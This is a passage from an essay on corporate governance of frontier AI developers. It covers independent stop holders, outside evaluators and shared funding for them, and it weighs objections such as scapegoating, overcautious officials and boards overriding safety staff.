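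The same committee, not the chief executive, should set her pay and assess her work, and it should meet her regularly without other executives present. She needs her own budget and direct access to test results and incident logs. NASA applies a similar test of independence to the people who check software that astronauts' lives depend on. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, these checkers have separate managers, a separate budget and a separate technical team.

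The outside evaluator needs a contract that the company can't cancel because she stopped a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying outside supervisors from a fund that all participating developers contribute to and an independent body manages. They also want a waiting period before a supervisor can take a job at a developer she has supervised. An evaluator who hopes the company will soon hire her may hesitate to stop its launch.

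### Objections and replies

A named owner could become a scapegoat. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's cases, the operator takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers. A company could do this to an executive by naming her as the decision owner while others controlled the budget and the timetable.

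The best protection against scapegoating is to name only someone who controls those things, as our company did. The reviewers must also be free to blame the organisation. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't want one person to answer for the failure of a whole institution, and the record they propose would show what everyone else contributed. Stop holders could become scapegoats too, since people would say after a disaster that the stop holders should have prevented it. Stop holders should therefore record how much time they had and what they couldn't see, as Apollo can in its reports on OpenAI.

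Good candidates might refuse such a job. British banks and insurers still fill posts that carry personal responsibility, although their managers have a clearer standard of conduct to meet. A developer could reassure candidates by promising to judge them on their decisions rather than on bad luck, and by paying for their legal defence. Some careful people would still refuse, and the developer might end up with someone who accepted the job because she didn't worry enough about the danger.

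Others might be too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare an overcautious official to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing to treat very sick patients. A second stop holder makes needless delays more likely. If each of our two would wrongly stop a safe model 10% of the time, independently of the other, at least one would do so 19% of the time. If stops last ten working days, needless ones would delay safe models by about two working days on average. That delay seems acceptable for a frontier model, provided that each stop ends automatically unless the board's committee extends it. Delays would grow if stop holders routinely asked for extensions, so the internal auditor should review those requests as well.

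A company could also produce all the right documents and change nothing. Staff might write trivial objections to fill the record, or everyone might know that the stop holder would never use her power. Swiss regulators raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used their strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. The company could rehearse by having the head of risk order a stop on an ordinary working day while an outsider timed how long staff took to halt the release. It could also publish how often objections changed a decision. If 30 objections over two years had changed nothing, the directors should ask why.

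A rehearsal won't protect the stop holder from a determined chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, reportedly because they thought he had withheld important information. After staff and others protested, he returned and several of the directors lost their seats. If a board can lose such a contest, so can a head of risk with a four-year contract. Her best protection may be publicity. A chief executive who removed her during a stop would have to explain it to employees, customers and regulators, and the outside evaluator could still stop the launch. But no internal rule would restrain a chief executive for long if the board and staff supported him.

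The redesign might also weaken everyone else's sense of responsibility, because an engineer may think that safety is now the head of risk's problem. Campos and colleagues point out that people several levels below senior management create and notice many of the risks, so a company needs them to stay attentive. Our engineer can't stop the release herself, but her result goes directly to three people who each have to respond, and knowing this may make her take more care over her report. No experiment has shown that this would happen at an AI developer, and staff might relax instead. A company could check by comparing how many concerns employees raise before and after the change.

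### What one developer can do alone

Any developer could name its risk owners, start an internal audit team and give an employee stop authority without asking anyone else. Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with even less, asking one developer to publish who holds each power, keep records of its decisions, report how long building and checking take, and say what it must finish before the next step. None of this reveals how its models work or requires it to slow down. The developer could measure the building and checking times itself until there is an outside supervisor, as long as it explained how.

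A developer could also sign a contract giving an outside evaluator the power to stop its releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues would wait until several developers had signed, because a company that stopped alone could lose ground to its rivals. This concern is stronger for a stop on training, which might last months, than for a ten-day stop on a release. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back for more than ten days without any agreement that their competitors would do the same.

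Shared funding for evaluators needs several companies, or donors who aren't connected to any of them. Contracts also have a weakness that no single developer can fix. A company that had to halt years of work could withdraw from the agreement or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers could refuse to deal with a developer that had no supervisor. They accept that this would restrain only willing companies, and that restraining the others would take a law.
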